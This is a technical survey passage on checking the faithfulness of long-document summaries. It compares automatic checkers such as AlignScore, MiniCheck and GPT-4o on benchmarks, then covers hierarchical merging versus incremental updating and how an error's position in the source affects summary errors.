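Neither version is very good at handling evidence spread over several sentences. "Ambulances must use a ford for nine months" follows from the second and third sentences of the bridge passage together, but no single sentence entails it, so every score in its column should be low.

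AlignScore splits the source into larger chunks of roughly 350 tokens, scores each summary sentence against every chunk, and averages the sentences' highest scores (*Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, 2024). The council's report would make about 46 chunks. If the whole bridge passage falls into one of them, the model can combine information from its sentences.

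*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a checker trained on examples designed to require combining information from more than one sentence. To make them, GPT-3.5 split a claim into atomic facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported it only together, then wrote a document containing all the sentences. Leaving out one sentence of a pair usually produced a very similar document that no longer supported the claim.

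On ten datasets, the best MiniCheck model had an average balanced accuracy of 74.7 percent, compared with 70.4 for AlignScore, 67.9 for SummaC-ZS and 75.3 for GPT-4. Checking about 13,000 claims cost 24 cents with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. These results are weak evidence of how well the checkers work on long documents, though, because none of the datasets requires a checker to connect widely separated pieces of evidence.

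### Asking a language model about each claim

A general-purpose language model can also serve as the checker. Usually, the summary is split into atomic claims and the model is asked whether the source supports each one. Splitting shows which part of a sentence is wrong, but it may not make the verdicts more accurate. In *MiniCheck*'s experiments, it raised GPT-4's average score by 0.3 points while doubling the cost, and it lowered the best MiniCheck model's average by 1.4 points.

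Kim and colleagues tried this procedure on seven of the shorter books in *FABLES*. The summaries of these books contained 723 claims that readers had labelled either faithful (654) or unfaithful (69). The researchers left out partly supported and unverifiable claims as too subjective for the test. A model received each claim with some evidence from the book and had to label the claim faithful or unfaithful.

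The table gives F1 scores for each label. For unfaithful claims, precision is the share of flagged claims that readers rejected, and recall is the share of rejected claims that the model flagged.

| Evidence | Model | F1 on faithful claims | F1 on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4 Turbo | 30.5 | 16.7 |
| Readers' quotations from the book | GPT-4 Turbo | 67.5 | 25.9 |
| Five passages from a keyword search | GPT-4 Turbo | 77.9 | 24.9 |
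| Whole book | GPT-4 Turbo | 93.2 | 38.6 |
| Whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 95.5 | 58.2 |

GPT-4 Turbo without the book did no better on unfaithful claims than a checker that flagged every claim, which would score 17.4. Even the best set-up, which used Claude 3 Opus, was unreliable. Its two F1 scores imply that it flagged 72 claims, only 41 of which readers had rejected, and missed the other 28 false claims.

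The same results look better when reported as balanced accuracy. Claude accepted 95 percent of the faithful claims and flagged 59 percent of the unfaithful ones, which average to 77 percent. When errors are rare, a checker can have a respectable balanced accuracy and still raise many false alarms.

Automatic checking worked much worse with passages found by keyword search or with the readers' own quotations than with the whole book. The quotations were often short and hard to understand out of context. One reader commented that some claims were so general that 20 or 30 quotations could have supported them. Claude had the most trouble with claims that concerned material outside the story, required common sense, or confused characters.

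None of the set-ups that used retrieved passages or the whole book detected any of the false claims in Claude 3 Opus's summaries. There were very few such claims, so Kim and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result. But a better summariser may well leave errors that are harder to detect, and checkers would then have to improve to maintain their detection rate.

Whatever the length of the summary, a checker also tends to accept a claim that matches its training data, even if the source doesn't mention it. If a barge did hit Harle Bridge and the checker's training data included the story, the checker might accept the barge summary. In *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) added true or false descriptions to short news summaries, such as "a city of the United Kingdom" or "a city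 in America" after "Belfast". Models had to classify each summary as faithful, containing a true addition or containing a false addition. Asked directly, GPT-4o scored an average F1 of only 46, against 32 for random guessing, and the true additions were the main difficulty.

### Eight collections of human judgements

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) tested checkers on longer sources in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*. Their collection, LongFormFact, combines eight existing datasets in which people had judged the faithfulness of summaries. It covers news, meetings, government reports, scientific articles and short stories. The average source length ranges from 767 words in one dataset to 7,644 in another, so the council's report is longer than a typical document in any of them.

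The checkers tested were GPT-4o and a newer MiniCheck model with seven billion parameters. The table shows the average balanced accuracy for different ways of dividing the source and combining the verdicts.

| Input and combination | MiniCheck | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole source at once | – | 64.1 |
| Pieces of fixed length, highest score | 59.6 | – |
| Separate sections, highest score | 63.3 | 63.3 |
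| Separate sections, average score | 58.1 | 59.9 |
| Separate sections, lowest score | 56.5 | 57.8 |

The best result, 64.1 percent, is much closer to guessing than to perfect agreement with people. It is also an average of very different results. When given the whole source, GPT-4o scored 80 percent on medical articles but only 52 percent on one collection of news stories.

Taking the highest score works better than averaging because most summary sentences draw on one part of the source. For example, a report might have five sections, and its summary might have one correct sentence about each. The section on bridges supports the sentence about Harle Bridge, but the sections on potholes and street lighting don't mention it. Averaging over the sections gives each sentence, and therefore the whole summary, only 20 percent, even though the summary is faithful. Taking the lowest score gives zero.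 Taking the highest gives 100 percent because each sentence then needs support from only one section.

The method can reject a claim that combines facts from different sections, even when the document as a whole supports it. It also accepts a false claim if the checker wrongly accepts it for just one section, which becomes more likely as the number of sections grows.

Giving GPT-4o the whole source avoids both drawbacks, but its accuracy can then depend on the order of the text. Wan and colleagues rearranged the documents or sections in each source, placing the ones most similar to the summary at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. In one news dataset, where the articles had originally been in random order, this raised the balanced accuracy from 52.2 to as high as 60.0 percent. Order can't affect a checker that processes each section separately, so Wan and colleagues recommend that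 method, taking the highest score, even though using the whole source did slightly better on average.

Some of the checkers' apparent errors may be mistakes by the people who labelled the summaries. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) cites work by Nahum and colleagues in which language models found likely labelling errors in such datasets, and relabelling by people substantially changed the results. The 64 percent figure may therefore slightly understate the checkers' performance, though the exact amount is unknown.

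### Rewording a summary without changing its meaning

If two summaries make the same claims in different words, a good metric should give them nearly the same score. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein tested whether six metrics do this in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (November 2025). They used GPT-4o to rewrite human-written summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. It paraphrased the summaries, replaced words with synonyms, used a smaller vocabulary, simplified the sentences, made the text more concise, inserted a sentence from the source, or rephrased statements as negations with the same meaning.

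For most metrics, the program searched the source for the sentences most similar to each summary sentence, added the neighbouring sentences, and kept the highest score. Scores changed most on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The table shows the averages for 351 summaries. BARTScore measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the source, and UniEval uses a model's answers to questions about the summary's quality.

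| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | More concise | Simplified | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

Paraphrasing alone lowered AlignScore by 14 points on a 100-point scale and SummaC-Conv by 12, while simplifying the sentences raised SummaC-ZS by 9. MiniCheck changed by at most one point with either edit. On the science fiction stories, most scores changed less, but making the summaries more concise still lowered AlignScore from 18 to 11.

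Many of the negated statements behind the large drops in the last column don't seem to be equivalent to the originals. An entailment model classified 54 to 68 percent of the sentences in the negated summaries as contradicting the original summary, compared with about 5 percent or less for every other kind of rewriting. In the example Mujahid and colleagues print, the original says certain neural networks learn from observations of fluids, and the rewritten version says they do not. A metric should give that sentence a low score. It is therefore doubtful that the large drops show a failure to recognise equivalent statements, as Mujahid and colleagues assume, and the drops for MiniCheck and UniEval may show that these metrics were working.

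AlignScore results also depended on how much source text was compared with each summary sentence. For the same court summaries, the average score was 0.36 with single source sentences, 0.52 with one neighbouring sentence included on each side, and 0.64 with two on each side. AlignScore results from two studies may therefore not be comparable. A score of 0.18 also doesn't mean that 18 percent of a summary is faithful, since story summaries carefully written by people averaged 0.18.

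### Checkers in 2026

*LongNovel* (August 2026) tests newer models on much longer sources. Its test set has 600 summaries of passages from Chinese and English novels, and half of the summaries contain hallucinations. Models made some of these hallucinations by mistake while summarising and inserted others on request. The checker rates the consistency of each summary as a whole, and a low rating counts as flagging it. The table gives balanced accuracy by passage length.

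| Checker | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8 | 60.8 | 53.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on LongNovel | 77.3 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 76.0 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 50.0 | 39.2 | 42.0 | 31.0 |

Most checkers did worse on the longest passages than on the shortest, but DeepSeek-v4-flash did not, so a longer source doesn't always make a checker do worse. There were only 100 summaries at 100,000 tokens, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for DeepSeek-v4-flash (75 to 90 percent) and GPT-5.2-chat (65 to 82 percent) overlap, so it is uncertain which of the two is better at that length.

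Training on similar examples made Qwen3-8B, a small model, competitive with much larger ones and raised its score at 100,000 tokens by 28 points, though some of that gain may come from learning what inserted errors look like. MiniCheck did worse than guessing on inputs longer than 16,000 tokens. Part of that result may reflect failures to give a usable rating, which the benchmark counts as wrong, because this version of MiniCheck has a context window of 32,000 tokens.

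The newer models are useful, but when errors are rare, a checker that scores 83 percent can still raise mostly false alarms. Among the 723 claims from *FABLES*, a checker that flagged 83 percent of the false claims and accepted 83 percent of the true ones would catch 57 of the 69 false claims. It would also flag 111 true ones, so about two thirds of its alarms would be false. *LongNovel* did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

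Checkers can look more accurate when they judge single sentences. In *Averaging Bias*, also from August 2026, Qwen3-32B disagreed with a human annotator on 10 to 14 percent of sentences, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 29 percent. The comparison covers 492 sentences and one annotator. The same Qwen model had a balanced accuracy of 58 to 60 percent in *LongNovel*, where it had to check a whole summary at once against a long source.

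### What a gain of a few points means

Suppose a researcher scores each summarising method by the share of its claims that a checker accepts. The checker flags 58 percent of unfaithful claims and wrongly flags 30 percent of faithful ones, so its balanced accuracy is 64 percent, about the same as the best result on LongFormFact.

| Method | Claims that are really unfaithful | Faithful claims wrongly flagged | Score |
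|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 67.2 |
| B | 5% | 30% | 68.6 |
| C | 10% | 27% | 69.9 |

Method B makes half as many errors as method A but scores only 1.4 points higher. Method C makes as many errors as A, but its wording is a little closer to the source, so the checker raises fewer false alarms. It scores 2.7 points higher than A, the highest of the three. Testing on more documents would make these scores more precise but wouldn't correct the ranking.

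A gain of a few points on one automatic score, or the lack of one, is weak evidence of whether a method makes summaries more faithful. The evidence is stronger when metrics that work in different ways agree, and much stronger when people have checked a sample of the claims against the source.

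## Summarising a book in pieces: hierarchical merging and incremental updating

People began merging summaries of a book's parts when models could take in only a few pages at once. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used OpenAI's GPT-3, which had a context window of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. The books they trained it on averaged more than 100,000 words.

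Wu and colleagues also had a problem with supervision, because their labellers, who were paid to write and judge summaries, needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it. Comparing two summaries of a short passage took a couple of minutes. The researchers split the task into small steps that people could check, so they could train a model to summarise whole books without asking anyone to read one.

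Their program cut an average book into about 200 passages and worked upwards in four steps.

| Step | Input | Limit for each summary (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One passage of about 600 tokens | 128 |
| 2 | 10 to 13 summaries from step 1 | 192 |
| 3 | Up to 8 summaries from step 2 | 384 |
| 4 | Up to 8 summaries from step 3 | 384 |

The same model did all four steps. It first learned to imitate the labellers' summaries, and then learned from their choices between pairs of its own summaries. Each input also included as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. For example, when the model summarised pages 5 and 6, it received summaries of the pages before them, but not the text of those earlier pages.

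Wu and colleagues tested the method on 40 popular books from 2020, each of which two labellers had read in full. On a scale from 1 to 7, just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15 percent scored 5. The model's average score was still well below that of human summaries. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than the summaries from any single step, which they attribute to errors accumulating from one step to the next.

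The training may have contributed to this, because labellers compared each summary only with its direct input. If a summary from step 1 said the wrong person died, a summary from step 2 that repeated the mistake counted as accurate.

### The two procedures in detail

By 2023, models could follow instructions well enough to summarise books without special training. Chang and colleagues turned hierarchical merging into a set of prompts and compared it with incremental updating. In both procedures, the program cuts a book of L tokens into about L/C chunks (rounded up) of at most C tokens each, always at the end of a sentence.

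In hierarchical merging, the program puts as many consecutive local summaries as possible into each merging call, then merges the results in the same way until only one summary is left. Each call after the first at a given level also includes earlier merged summaries from that level as context.

The context window W limits how many summaries fit in a call. The instructions, the summaries and the earlier context must together be shorter than W − G, where G is the space reserved for the new summary and can differ between levels. If the new summary is too long, the program prompts the model to generate it again.

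A book of 190,000 tokens splits into 47 chunks of up to 4,096 tokens, and the model summarises each chunk in a separate call. If the context window is 8,192 tokens, the instructions for merging take up 300, and the program reserves 1,200 for the new summary and 1,200 for earlier context, each merging call has room for ten chunk summaries of 500 tokens. Five calls merge the 47 summaries into five, and one more call merges those into the final summary, which makes 53 calls in total. A claim from any chapter passes through three of them.

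In incremental updating, the model rewrites one running summary after each chunk, with an extra call to condense it whenever it gets too long. Chang and colleagues needed the extra call because the models kept adding material and seldom removed any, even when the prompt gave a target length. For the same book, updating takes 47 calls, plus any calls to condense the summary. The earlier a claim appears in the book, the more of the 47 calls it passes through, from all of them for the first chunk to one for the last.

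The prompts for both procedures instruct the model to cover key events, characters and motives in chronological order, introduce each character briefly at first mention, and make the summary read "as though it is written in one go". They do not instruct it to leave a question open if the chunk doesn't answer it. A model summarising chapter 30 may therefore have to introduce someone whom the author introduced in chapter 2, which could lead it to guess. The guidelines for Wu and colleagues' labellers, by contrast, included an instruction to mark uncertainty in square brackets, for example with "[maybe]".

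### 353 errors against 840

Chang and colleagues bought 100 books that had been published within the previous year and averaged 190,000 tokens. GPT-4 summarised each book with both procedures, using chunks of 4,096 tokens and summaries of at most 1,200 tokens.

Four experienced proofreaders then read the summaries without the books. They highlighted any passage that confused them and wrote a question about it, such as "Who is this mysterious man?" They marked 353 errors in the summaries made by merging and 840 in those made by updating. In a later check, a second proofreader agreed at least partly with about 80 percent of the marked passages, but nobody measured how many errors the first reader had missed.

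Chang and colleagues sorted the errors into eight types. The table shows the number of errors per 100 sentences.

| Type | What confuses the reader | Merging | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | The summary mentions a person, place or object without explaining it | 3.71 | 7.30 |
| Event omission | It mentions an event but leaves out key details | 2.27 | 4.25 |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing | 1.21 | 2.75 |
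| Discontinuity | The story jumps in time or perspective | 1.56 | 2.23 |
| Duplication | The same information appears twice | 1.18 | 2.12 |
| Salience | A detail has no bearing on the main plot | 1.03 | 1.42 |
| Inconsistency | Two statements conflict | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Language | The grammar or wording is unclear | 0.71 | 0.82 |

Updated summaries contained 2.4 times as many errors in total as merged ones, but only about 1.7 times as many per sentence. The rates in the table add up to about 22 errors per 100 sentences for updating and 13 for merging. The rest of the gap apparently comes from length, since these figures imply about 38 sentences per summary for updating and 28 for merging.

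This experiment measured coherence, meaning whether a summary makes sense by itself, but not faithfulness. A reader who doesn't have the book can't tell that a clear, sensible sentence is false. Chang and colleagues did not evaluate faithfulness directly because the books were so long, although they noticed faithfulness errors from every set-up they tried. In a later test, both procedures lowered faithfulness.

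Inconsistency is the error type most closely related to faithfulness, because two conflicting statements can't normally both match the book. In one summary, for example, a man named Proctor marries his brother Malcolm to Cynthia. The proofreader had understood Cynthia to be the men's mother, so the summary probably got at least one relationship wrong. Inconsistency is also the only type on which merging did no better than updating. The difference of 0.06 errors per 100 sentences is too small to favour either procedure, and merging's advantage on the other seven types is little evidence of which procedure produces fewer false statements.

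Merging produced fewer errors, but the same proofreaders did not clearly prefer its summaries. When they compared the two summaries of each book, they preferred merging overall in 54 cases out of 100 and updating in 44, with two ties, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They preferred updating for its level of detail in 83 cases, and merging for its structure in 59 and its logic in 53.

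### Larger chunks and fewer rewrites

To compare more models, Chang and colleagues used GPT-4 to check each summary, sentence by sentence, for the eight types of error. BooookScore is the percentage of sentences in which it found none. The scores were close to those based on the human annotations: 90.8 against 89.4 for merging, and 82.4 against 82.1 for updating.

| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Merging | Updating |
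|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.3 | 90.9 |
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 81.5 | 64.5 |

An average book has 93 chunks of 2,048 tokens, so the model rewrites the running summary 92 times. With chunks of 88,000 tokens, it rewrites the summary only twice. Claude 2's score for updating rose by 12 points with the larger chunks, while its score for merging hardly changed, so the number of rewrites seems to explain much of updating's disadvantage. Chang and colleagues also point out that updating is a harder task, because the model must decide in each call what to add, what to remove and whether to reorganise the summary. A small LLaMA 2 model couldn't do this and just copied text from the chunks until it ran out of space.

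They also tried updating on science fiction stories of 4,000 to 6,000 words, most of which GPT-4 could process in a single pass. The single pass scored 14.9 on a version of ROUGE, compared with 13.7 for updating with chunks of 512 tokens and 13.2 with chunks of 256. These differences are small and ROUGE is a poor measure of quality, but they favour the single pass.

### How cutting up a text creates false statements

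Suppose the council's report also explains how Harle Bridge came to close, and the story is spread over three chunks. The right-hand column shows the local summaries a model might produce.

| Chunk | Text | Local summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth Marsh, the county engineer, inspected Harle Bridge in January and reported that it was safe for all traffic. Daniel Marsh's quarry sends forty lorries a day across it. | The county engineer, Ruth Marsh, found Harle Bridge safe in January. Daniel Marsh's quarry sends lorries across it. |
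| 2 | In February Marsh asked the council to ban lorries from the bridge. The request surprised the councillors, who refused it by five votes to four. | Councillor Marsh proposed a ban on lorries in February but lost the vote by five to four. |
| 3 | In March inspectors found cracks in two piers and closed the bridge. The January inspection had covered only the deck. The engineer resigned, although four councillors had voted for her lorry ban. | Inspectors found cracks in two piers in March and closed the bridge. The engineer, who had wanted to ban lorries, resigned. |

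The second chunk doesn't explain who Marsh is, so "Councillor Marsh" is a reasonable guess, but it is wrong. Incremental updating might not prevent the error, because the running summary contains two people called Marsh and the one with the lorries is Daniel. Only the word "her" in the third chunk shows that Ruth made the request.

Wu and colleagues found an example in *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model had only the passage and summarised it as a request for "her hand in marriage".

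Wu and colleagues' labellers reported confusion between characters more than any other problem. In one summary of *In an Instant*, a novel by Suzanne Redfearn, Mo dies in a crash and later watches her mother at a wedding. According to a labeller who read the book, it is Mo's friend Finn who dies and then watches over her family as a ghost. Wu and colleagues suspect that joining summaries made such mix-ups worse.

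A model can also fill in missing information from its training data. When Wu and colleagues renamed many of the characters in a Harry Potter book, including Voldemort, their model still translated "you-know-who" as Voldemort.

A chunk can also lack other kinds of information. In *Don't Scroll Back*, Min and Song (2026) study summaries of short stretches of long conversations and distinguish three kinds of gap. A referential gap is a missing identity, like Marsh's. An attribute gap is a missing property or state, such as the January inspection's conclusion, which the third chunk doesn't mention. A relational gap is a missing cause or logical link. The second chunk reports that the request surprised the councillors, but the reason, that the engineer had just called the bridge safe, is in the first.

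The first local summary accurately reflects its chunk. The third chunk undermines that summary by revealing that nobody had inspected the piers, but the model had no access to the third chunk when it summarised the first. The third local summary then leaves out the fact about the deck, which seems unimportant to anyone who hasn't read that the engineer declared the bridge safe. Wu and colleagues mention mystery novels as a similar case, because an early detail may matter only once the ending is known.

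Updating has an advantage here because the call with the third chunk also contains the running summary, so the model can correct the statement about safety if the summary still includes it. But *Parallel LLM Reasoning for Bias-Resilient, Robust Conceptual Abstraction* (2026) warns that when a model reads a text in order, early or dominant ideas shape its interpretation of later passages.

**Local summaries can disagree.** In the second local summary a councillor proposes the ban, but in the third it is the engineer who wants it. Chang and colleagues observed a similar contradiction in GPT-4's summary of the family saga *A History of Burning*. The summary describes the parentage of a character called Hari correctly in one place and incorrectly in another.

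**A merge without the source.** The model has to turn the local summaries into one smooth account without access to the report, and might write:

> Harle Bridge was safe in January, but its piers cracked over the next two months. Councillor Marsh and the county engineer both wanted to ban lorries.

The report doesn't support either sentence. Nothing in it or in the local summaries indicates that the cracks appeared after the inspection. The model added that detail, which reconciles "safe in January" with "cracks in March". It also turned one person into two, which removes the disagreement about who proposed the ban. The result reads coherently, so a proofreader in Chang and colleagues' experiment would have had no reason to mark it. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* reports that repeated merging can amplify hallucinations, and proposes giving the model relevant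 parts of the source again.

Despite these problems, some people recommend summarising in pieces as a remedy for hallucination, including Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*. The argument for doing so is that models also make more mistakes when the input is very long. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, offer a way to weigh the two effects. They express the score of a system that works in pieces, as a fraction of the ideal score, as a product:

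ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(merging) × ρ(model)

The first factor is the best result possible when each chunk is processed separately, the second is how much of that result remains after imperfect merging, and the third is how much remains after mistakes within the chunks. Smaller chunks tend to raise the third factor but can lower the first. In the paper's experiments with texts of 128,000 tokens, processing the text in chunks improved summaries but failed on a task that required inferring characters from dialogue. Making neighbouring chunks overlap by 1,000 tokens helped little.

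These results come from 2024 models, which handled long inputs less well than current ones. The summaries were scored with ROUGE, so a better score doesn't mean they were more faithful. The character task may be a better guide for novels, where the most common complaint was that the model mixed up characters.

### Do errors grow from level to level?

If every call can damage a claim, more calls should mean more damage. As an illustration, suppose each call leaves a claim intact with probability 0.97, regardless of what happened in earlier calls. After n calls, the probability that the claim is still intact is 0.97ⁿ. For a claim from the first chunk of a 190,000-token book, this gives:

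| Procedure | Calls | Probability that the claim is intact |
|---|---|---|
| Merging with three levels | 3 | 0.91 |
| Updating, chunks of 88,000 tokens | 3 | 0.91 |
| Updating, chunks of 4,096 tokens | 47 | 0.24 |
| Updating, chunks of 2,048 tokens | 93 | 0.06 |

The 0.97 is invented, and real errors are unlikely to be so regular. A model may copy a prominent claim unchanged through dozens of rewrites and lose a minor one immediately. Losing a claim is an omission rather than a false statement, and a later call can remove a false claim as easily as a true one. So the table shows why the number of calls could matter, but it doesn't predict an error rate.

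Two theoretical results describe the same process in terms of information. *ConCise* (2026), a paper on answering questions in several steps, argues that a running summary loses information about early facts because each new version replaces the last. This argument holds if the early facts never come up again, but novels often remind readers of what happened earlier. *MaxIM* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, if each update loses at most ε of the relevant information, t updates lose at most tε. The same result shows that a running summary need not lose any relevant information if it has room for all of it.

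Running out of room is still a problem for recent models. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows a summary that gpt-6-luna rewrote over 50 sessions with a user. The summary included the user's loyalty to a skincare brand called VelvetEssence. The line about the brand stayed almost unchanged from session 8 to session 30, but it moved from 40 percent of the way through the summary to 93 percent. In the next five sessions, the summary exceeded its word limit even after a second attempt, and the program cut off the end. By session 50 the brand was gone, and the only line about skincare concerned the user's niece. The fact was lost because the summary kept growing, a tendency Chang and colleagues had noticed in 2023, and not because the model distorted it.

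Repeated summarising can also replace unusual facts with ordinary ones. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) placed 20 unusual project decisions in a conversation of 88 turns, including a response-time limit of 73 milliseconds instead of the usual 100. It then simulated a long project in which a model summarised the conversation, more work followed, and the model summarised the summary. The decisions tended to revert to the defaults. This is worse than an omission, because someone who reads "100 milliseconds" has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

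*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) also found that longer chains of calls distorted information more, but it mainly tested models translating a text back and forth between languages. Unlike a summary, a translation is supposed to keep everything, so those results may not carry over to summaries.

Few researchers have checked a tree of summaries level by level, but the closest thing to a direct test, in *RAPTOR* (2024), was reassuring. The paper describes a search system that groups related passages, has GPT-3.5 Turbo summarise each group, and then summarises the summaries. The system's developers checked 150 summaries from 40 stories by hand and found hallucinations in six (4 percent), none of which reappeared at a higher level.

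Six cases are too few to conclude that errors don't spread. If a third of all hallucinations were passed on, there would still be a 9 percent chance of seeing none among six. Most of the hallucinations were also minor, and the next summary is most likely to leave out minor details. An error about who died or who proposed the ban would probably survive, because any good summary has to include that information.

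## Where in the document and where in the summary errors fall

Summarizing in a single pass avoids rewriting a claim repeatedly, but the model then receives the whole document at once, and how well it uses a passage may depend on where the passage is. Liu and colleagues made this effect well known in 2024 with *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models a question and several documents, one of which contained the answer, and the models did best when that document was near the beginning or the end. Wan and colleagues, who also compiled the LongFormFact collection, tested whether summaries are also less faithful to the middle of a document.

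### Faithfulness by position in the source

Wan and colleagues used six collections of documents. For five of them, they had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Mixtral each summarise 100 inputs. The inputs in the sixth, SummHay, average about 88,000 words, so to save money Wan and colleagues reused existing summaries by GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Measuring faithfulness by position is complicated because a summary covers some documents in more detail than others. Take the earlier example of a faithful summary with one sentence about each of a report's five sections. Checked against any one section, it scores only 20 percent, which reflects how much of the summary is about that section, not how many mistakes it makes. Wan and colleagues therefore credit each sentence to the document (or section) that supports it best and ignore its scores against the others.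 If M(i, j) is the checker's score for sentence j against document i, the two quantities are:

- coverage of document i: the average of M(i, j) over all sentences
- faithfulness to document i: the average of M(i, j) over the sentences that score highest against document i

In the example, each section has 20 percent coverage and 100 percent faithfulness. If the sentence about the third section contains a wrong number and its best score drops to 0.1, faithfulness to that section falls to 10 percent, while the other four stay at 100.

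The method is least reliable for false sentences. If a summary of the council's report falsely claims that a barge hit Harle Bridge, no section supports the claim, so the method assigns the sentence to whichever section scores slightly higher than the rest. Wan and colleagues compared their method with SuperPAL, a program trained to match summary sentences with source sentences. The two methods' results had a correlation of 0.74 and showed the same general patterns.

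MiniCheck did the scoring, one document at a time.

| Collection | Input | Average words | Where summaries were most faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiXScience | 5 research abstracts | 805 | Mainly the beginning |
| PubMed | 5 sections of a medical paper | 2,850 | Beginning and end |
| MultiNews | 5 news articles | 4,926 | Beginning and end |
| ArXiv | 5 sections of a scientific paper | 5,826 | Beginning and end (for Mixtral, mainly the beginning) |
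| DiverseSumm | 10 articles on one news event | 7,562 | No U-shape; closer to a straight line |
| SummHay | 100 articles or conversations | 87,913 | Away from the middle for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus; the middle for Gemini 1.5 Pro |

A U-shaped curve was the most common result but far from universal. Wan and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with GPT-4o as the checker and found similar but smoother curves.

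A U-shape doesn't by itself show that position causes errors, because the middle sections of a scientific paper usually contain methods and detailed results, which a model could get wrong wherever they appeared. Lower faithfulness to the middle articles in MultiNews and the middle abstracts in MultiXScience is better evidence that position matters, because those articles and abstracts are in random order.

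### Moving the important documents

Reordering the input documents helps to separate the effect of position from that of content. Wan and colleagues rearranged the documents as in their test of checkers, but judged importance by similarity to a reference summary. With five documents ranked from 1 (most important) to 5, the middle arrangement might be 4-2-1-3-5. GPT-4o summarised every version, and the table shows the faithfulness of the whole summary.

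| Collection | Original order | Important first | Important in the middle | Important last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that summaries are generally most faithful with the original order or with the important documents first. The table doesn't support the second part, because putting the important documents first never gave the highest score. They also note that the middle arrangement changed the scores most, by an average of 4.3 points. That average counts increases and decreases alike, and the middle arrangement scored highest on ArXiv and PubMed.

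The results look more orderly when the scientific papers are considered separately. Moving the important sections of a paper to the middle didn't lower the scores, although the differences of one or two points could be due to chance. This suggests that the U-shape for scientific papers depends a lot on what their middle sections contain. In MultiNews and MultiXScience, the two collections of short inputs in random order, the middle arrangement gave the lowest score, as a position effect would predict. But the original random order scored higher than all three arrangements in both collections, which a simple theory of position can't explain.

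The largest effect by far was on SummHay, where faithfulness was 22 points higher when the important documents came last than when they came first. Wan and colleagues suggest that models give more weight to the end when the input is very long.

Wan and colleagues gradually lengthened the input by having the models summarise one document, then the first two, and so on. They left out SummHay because of the cost. On PubMed and ArXiv, faithfulness fell as the input grew and then recovered. On MultiNews it rose steadily for most models, and on MultiXScience, which had the shortest inputs, it fell. Wan and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain length a model "switches modes" and focuses on the later documents.

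The recovery could also have less interesting causes. More documents give the checker more chances to accept a false sentence. The prompts also set a fixed number of sentences, such as six for an ArXiv paper, and with more text to choose from, a model can fill them with material that is easier to summarise correctly. The test is also weak evidence about what happens at 88,000 words, because its inputs never exceeded ten documents.

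### Elaborate remedies and a plain prompt

Wan and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias in GPT-4o's summaries of all the collections except SummHay. They tested four approaches:

- adding a request to pay special attention to the top, middle or bottom articles
- hierarchical merging, either two summaries at a time or all at once
- incremental updating
- summarising the documents in different orders and asking the model to combine the results

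The added requests helped somewhat. Asking GPT-4o to focus on the middle raised faithfulness to the middle documents on ArXiv and DiverseSumm. But on PubMed, asking it to focus on the top articles raised faithfulness to the middle ones more. Wan and colleagues report that the request to focus on the top also raised faithfulness to the *last* document in four of the five collections. If that isn't a typo, the requests' effects were only loosely related to the positions they named.

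The other three approaches did worse than the plain prompt on every collection. With incremental updating, some positions had no score on three collections, apparently because no sentence in the final summaries matched the documents at those positions. The model tended either to keep its existing summary, which was about the first document, or to replace it with material from the last. A limit of six sentences probably encouraged this. Chang and colleagues allowed 1,200 tokens, and their models tended to keep too much instead.

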